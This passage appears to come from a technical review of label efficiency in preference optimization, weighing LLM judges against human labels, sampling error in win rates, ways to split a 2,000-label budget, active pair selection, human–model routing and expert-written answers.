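Kim and colleagues' "3.3% of the labels" is a saving in GPT-4 labels, because a GPT-4 model labelled UltraFeedback. A GPT-4 model also judged the results, since AlpacaEval 2.0 uses one as its judge. Lee and colleagues' figure of $10–30 per comparison is for expert labels, so it doesn't apply to this saving.

The table lists where the labels came from in some of the main experiments, and who or what judged the results.

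| Study | Source of the labels | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, SPA | GPT-4 | GPT-4 models |
| Lee and colleagues, SSPO | GPT-4 | GPT-4 models |
| Chen and colleagues, DICE | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Xia and colleagues, DB-DPO | Claude Haiku 5.5 and a classifier | Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and a classifier |
| Ko and colleagues, SeRA | People, in some experiments | Claude 3 |
| Afzali and colleagues, CW-PO | People | Reward model and GPT-4 |
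| Galatolo and Beloucif | People | LLM judge, with a small human test |
| Liu and colleagues, RSO | People | Reward model, LLM judge and crowdworkers |
| Pham and colleagues, images | People | Automatic score and human raters |

None of these studies plots human-judged quality against the number of human labels for plain DPO. Pham and colleagues come closest, with an apparent fourfold reduction in human labels, as measured by an automatic score. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on all the human labels, so the reduction was probably somewhat smaller by the definition used here.

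An automatic judge may be adequate for some purposes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested how well language models estimate the share of a demographic group that would call a text toxic. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Individual labels are noisy, so a model's estimate for a single text can easily be more accurate than one or two of them. But averaging over hundreds of prompts removes the noise in the human labels, but not the model's bias.

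*Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how large that bias can be. Two people each compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. They chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Four of five LLM judges chose markdown almost every time. The human sample is too small to clearly distinguish 57% from an even split, but the gap between the people and those four LLM judges is too wide to be noise.

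### Which gaps survive sampling error

A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.9 points with 300 human comparisons. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so 300 comparisons can't distinguish a true win rate of 55% from an even match. A developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, but only about 200 for a true rate of 60%.

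The formula covers only the choice of prompts, but training again with different seed labels also changes the result. Over three seed sets, SPA's length-controlled win rate averaged 15.46%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With three runs, the usual 95% interval goes from about 11.8% to 19.1%, so its lower end is level with the strongest baseline, at 11.98%. Kim and colleagues give 13.36% as the lower confidence limit and note that it exceeds this baseline, but they calculated it by subtracting the variance from the mean (15.46 − 2.10), which doesn't give a confidence limit.

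The table applies these calculations to some earlier results, using a standard error of 0.8 points for a single length-controlled win rate. It treats the two policies as independent, which probably overstates the error slightly because they answer the same prompts.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Larger than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA and DPO on the same 2,000 labels, three seed sets | 6.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
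| SPA with 2,000 labels and Zephyr with 60,000 | 3.6 | 1.9 | Borderline |
| SPA with and without label smoothing | 1.0 | 1.1 | No |
| Plain DPO with 6,113 labels and with 611 | 1.0 | 1.1 | No |
| SSPO and plain DPO, 611 labels | 9.7 | 1.1 | Yes |
| SSPO and DPO with added fine-tuning, 611 labels | 0.2 | 1.1 | No |
| RSO and plain DPO, raters' first choices on summaries | 27 | about 10 | Yes |
| RSO and plain DPO, raters' first choices on dialogues | 16 | about 8 | Borderline |

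The standard error for SPA and Zephyr includes the variation between seed sets. The RSO figures assume about 60 examples per task. Most of the large gaps between a new method and plain DPO on the same few labels are bigger than chance would explain. Most of the small gaps, which papers use to argue for individual components or to claim a tie with full labelling, could be due to chance.

### Dividing 2,000 labels

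A developer who can afford 2,000 human labels could reasonably start with 1,000 for training, 400 for checking and correcting the judge, and 600 for the final test. No experiment has established the best division, so the size of each share should depend on what that many labels can achieve.

**Training.** Going from 1,000 seed labels to 2,000 raised SPA's win rate by 3.9 points, so holding back 1,000 can noticeably lower the win rate. The exact figure is uncertain because the seed sets varied so much. A larger share of the labels should go to training when the preferences are unusual, since an existing judge is unlikely to capture them.

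**Correction.** If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, 200 labels measure that agreement to within about 6 points. Two batches of 200, one before training and one on the policy's later answers, would reveal only a large decline in agreement. It makes sense to label the first 100 pairs before dividing the rest. If the judge and people disagree on more than about a quarter of them, plain correction isn't worth using, and the developer can move most of the labels reserved for it into training.

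When an outside LLM is the judge, the corrected DPO loss uses each human label both to correct the judge and to train the policy, so the training and correction shares can be a single set of 1,400 labels. The two shares must stay separate if the developer trains the judge on human labels, because a judge makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new data.

A test with 600 comparisons has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. With 200 comparisons it would be 3.5, too large to detect most of the gains described so far, while 1,200 would lower it only to 1.4. The developer should set aside money and prompts for the test rather than label a test set in advance, because people need to compare the answers that the finished policies write.

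The 600 comparisons can also test a claim that a new method needs fewer human labels. The developer trains one policy with the new method on 350 of the other 1,400 labels and another with plain DPO on all 1,400, then has people compare their answers. If people prefer the new method's answers half the time, it needs about a quarter as many labels as DPO to produce answers of similar quality. The win rate has a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The label count must include every human label the method depends on, including those used to train a borrowed reward model.

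The test is no longer fair once its results influence training. If a developer tries five equally good variants and reports the one with the highest score on 600 comparisons, that score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. The developer can instead use an LLM judge to choose between variants and save the human test for the final comparison.

The judge can also make the final test more precise. Under the earlier assumptions of 10,000 judge labels, 15% disagreement and a 10-point bias, 600 human labels would be worth about 970. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes a related approach, using the judge's error rates to correct the score after judging. If the judge recognises a fraction s₁ of the policy's true wins and s₀ of its true losses, and awards it wins at a rate p, the corrected win rate is

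(p + s₀ − 1) / (s₀ + s₁ − 1).

With p = 60%, s₁ = 85% and s₀ = 70%, the corrected rate is 54.5%. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles the standard error, and uncertainty about s₀ and s₁ increases it further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than scores for one model, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. The human labels should therefore cover answers from both policies being compared.

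### Choosing which pairs people label

Most experiments choose the labelled pairs at random. Active preference learning looks for pairs whose labels will teach the model more, and could stretch the training share further. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule based on confidence intervals. Their reward model estimates the margin between the two answers in each pair, and the interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. For a pair with estimated margin m and an interval extending a distance D each way, the rule picks the pair with the largest value of

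D − |m|.

This is how far the interval reaches past zero, where the preferred answer changes. Consider three invented pairs:

| Pair | Estimated margin | Interval | D − \|m\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

Zhao and Jun's rule chooses B. Selecting the widest interval would give A, whose preferred answer is already clear, and selecting the smallest margin would give C, whose margin is already known to be tiny.

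They prove a guarantee for a more complex version, which plans whole batches of labels. With high probability, it identifies the preferred answer in every pair, and the main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

ρ* = min over allocations of [max over pairs of (variance of the estimated margin / squared true margin)].

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, while this guarantee improves when most pairs are easy. The guarantee is close to a theoretical lower limit, within a factor that depends on the largest true margin. For the simpler rule, they analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, one with a small margin ε and the rest with a margin of 1. Choosing the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 labels,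 ignoring constants and logarithms.

Reaching the guarantee's goal can take many labels, however. If people prefer one answer in a pair 52% of the time, identifying that answer from that pair alone takes about 2,400 labels, compared with about 15 if they prefer it 75% of the time. Yet a policy loses very little by getting the 52% pair wrong. The guaranteed algorithm also collects a fresh set of labels for its final fit, because the proof requires that the choice of pairs not depend on those labels. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun's method did better than five alternatives at about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, which is at least 100 labels per pair on average.

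Zhao and Jun's experiments with real preferences are closer to practice. On the Anthropic data, they trained a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the simpler rule gave higher accuracy than random selection and four other methods. Its reward model also selected better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two outside reward models, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun report accuracy at given budgets rather than the number of labels saved. They also didn't train a policy with DPO, so their results don't show how much the extra accuracy would improve one.

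Results on active selection with DPO policies conflict. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) found that active exploration needed fewer labels than other online methods on Reddit summaries, with a preference model in place of human judges. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection in online DPO. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several automatic judges, from a small classifier to GPT-5. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle. The extra time might be acceptable if each human label cost several dollars, but only if the selected labels were better.

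The two rules are almost opposites, so Oh and colleagues' result is limited evidence about Zhao and Jun's. Oh and colleagues first selected the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the *largest* gap in implicit reward. The policy already orders those pairs confidently, so it may have learned little from their labels.

Active selection did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with random pairs, some runs with one judge collapsed, which lowered average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. In other experiments, win rates with a weak judge exceeded 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points, so a developer should run a capability test alongside the preference test.

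Random selection is a sound default for the training share of the labels, and it is needed for the correction and test shares. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 40% of the doubtful pairs, which make up a fifth of the data, and on 10% of the rest. The true disagreement rate is 16%, but labelling only the doubtful pairs would give an estimate of 40%. Developers who select pairs actively for correction must record each pair's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

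### Routing pairs between people and models

Routing sends the doubtful pairs to people and the rest to a model. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from a general-purpose LLM, trains a reward model on them, and uses its scores to find pairs the LLM probably labelled wrongly, which people then check. The paper reports matching the quality of full human annotation with less than half the human effort. But the reward model will learn any consistent bias in the LLM's labels, and the affected pairs will look correctly labelled, so people should also check a random sample of the remaining pairs.

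*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes some confident pairs among those it sends to an outside labeller, called an oracle. The method samples several solutions to each problem and measures what share reach the same final answer. It marks the most common answer as chosen and the least common as rejected. The oracle checks the problems with the least agreement, as well as problems where agreement is high but the model's internal representations are far from those of problems it has already solved correctly.

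On one base model, four rounds of CoAct raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 23.5% to 43.6%. Random selection of the oracle's labels reached 34.6%, and the best alternative reached 39.4%. On the harder MATH problems, CoAct initially trailed random selection, with 8.5% against 11.4% after one round. The method also relies on problems having a final answer to count. Eight summaries of a Reddit post have no such answer, and a policy that pads all eight would look perfectly consistent.

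Xu and colleagues also give a theorem on when model labels help. With N_o correct labels and N_m model labels that are wrong at random with probability ε, training on both reduces the shortfall from the best policy by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_m(1 − 2ε)² / N_o).

For 500 correct labels and 10,000 model labels with 20% errors, the factor is about 2.9. With 40% errors, it is 1.3. The formula never drops below 1, which implies that adding model labels can't hurt. This follows from the assumption that errors are random in both directions. In practice, mixing labels slightly harmed one of Pham and colleagues' image models.

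The factor (1 − 2ε)² also gives a possible way to convert savings in GPT-4 labels into savings in human labels. If each person picks the more popular answer 75% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the Anthropic data, a human label is worth a quarter of a perfectly consistent one. A method that needs 2,000 consistent labels might then need about 8,000 human labels. This estimate is rough, since GPT-4 isn't perfectly consistent either, but it is a reason not to assume that the "3.3% of the labels" figure applies unchanged to human data.

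Human labels can also help a model label pairs without further training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving LLM annotators the guidelines written for human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set. A developer could use part of the training share as examples, then use the correction share to check whether they make the judge agree more with human labels.

### Paying experts for answers

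A developer could pay experts to produce the chosen answers instead of paying for comparisons. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this for models that read text aloud. The chosen answers were either recordings of people or synthetic speech from a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected answers came from the model in training. The table gives word error rates (%) after DPO, where lower is better.

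| Chosen speech | CosyVoice, LibriTTS | CosyVoice, SEED | GPT-SoVITS, LibriTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.87 | 4.27 | 9.50 |
| Human recordings | 4.59 | 6.33 | 18.12 |
| Synthetic speech | 3.27 | 2.60 | 7.54 |

Human recordings made both models worse, while the cheaper synthetic speech improved them. This may be partly because the models represent speech as a limited set of tokens. After conversion into CosyVoice's tokens, the recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility, while the synthetic speech kept its advantage. The loss function also mattered. Human recordings slightly improved CosyVoice under two alternatives to DPO that treat chosen and rejected answers separately.

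The result suggests buying a small batch of expert answers first. A developer could train one policy on 100 expert answers and another on 100 answers from a stronger model, then use some of the test labels to compare the two before paying experts for more. The result doesn't show that expert answers are not worth buying for a chatbot, because it comes from automatic measurements of single runs, and speech tokens differ from text.
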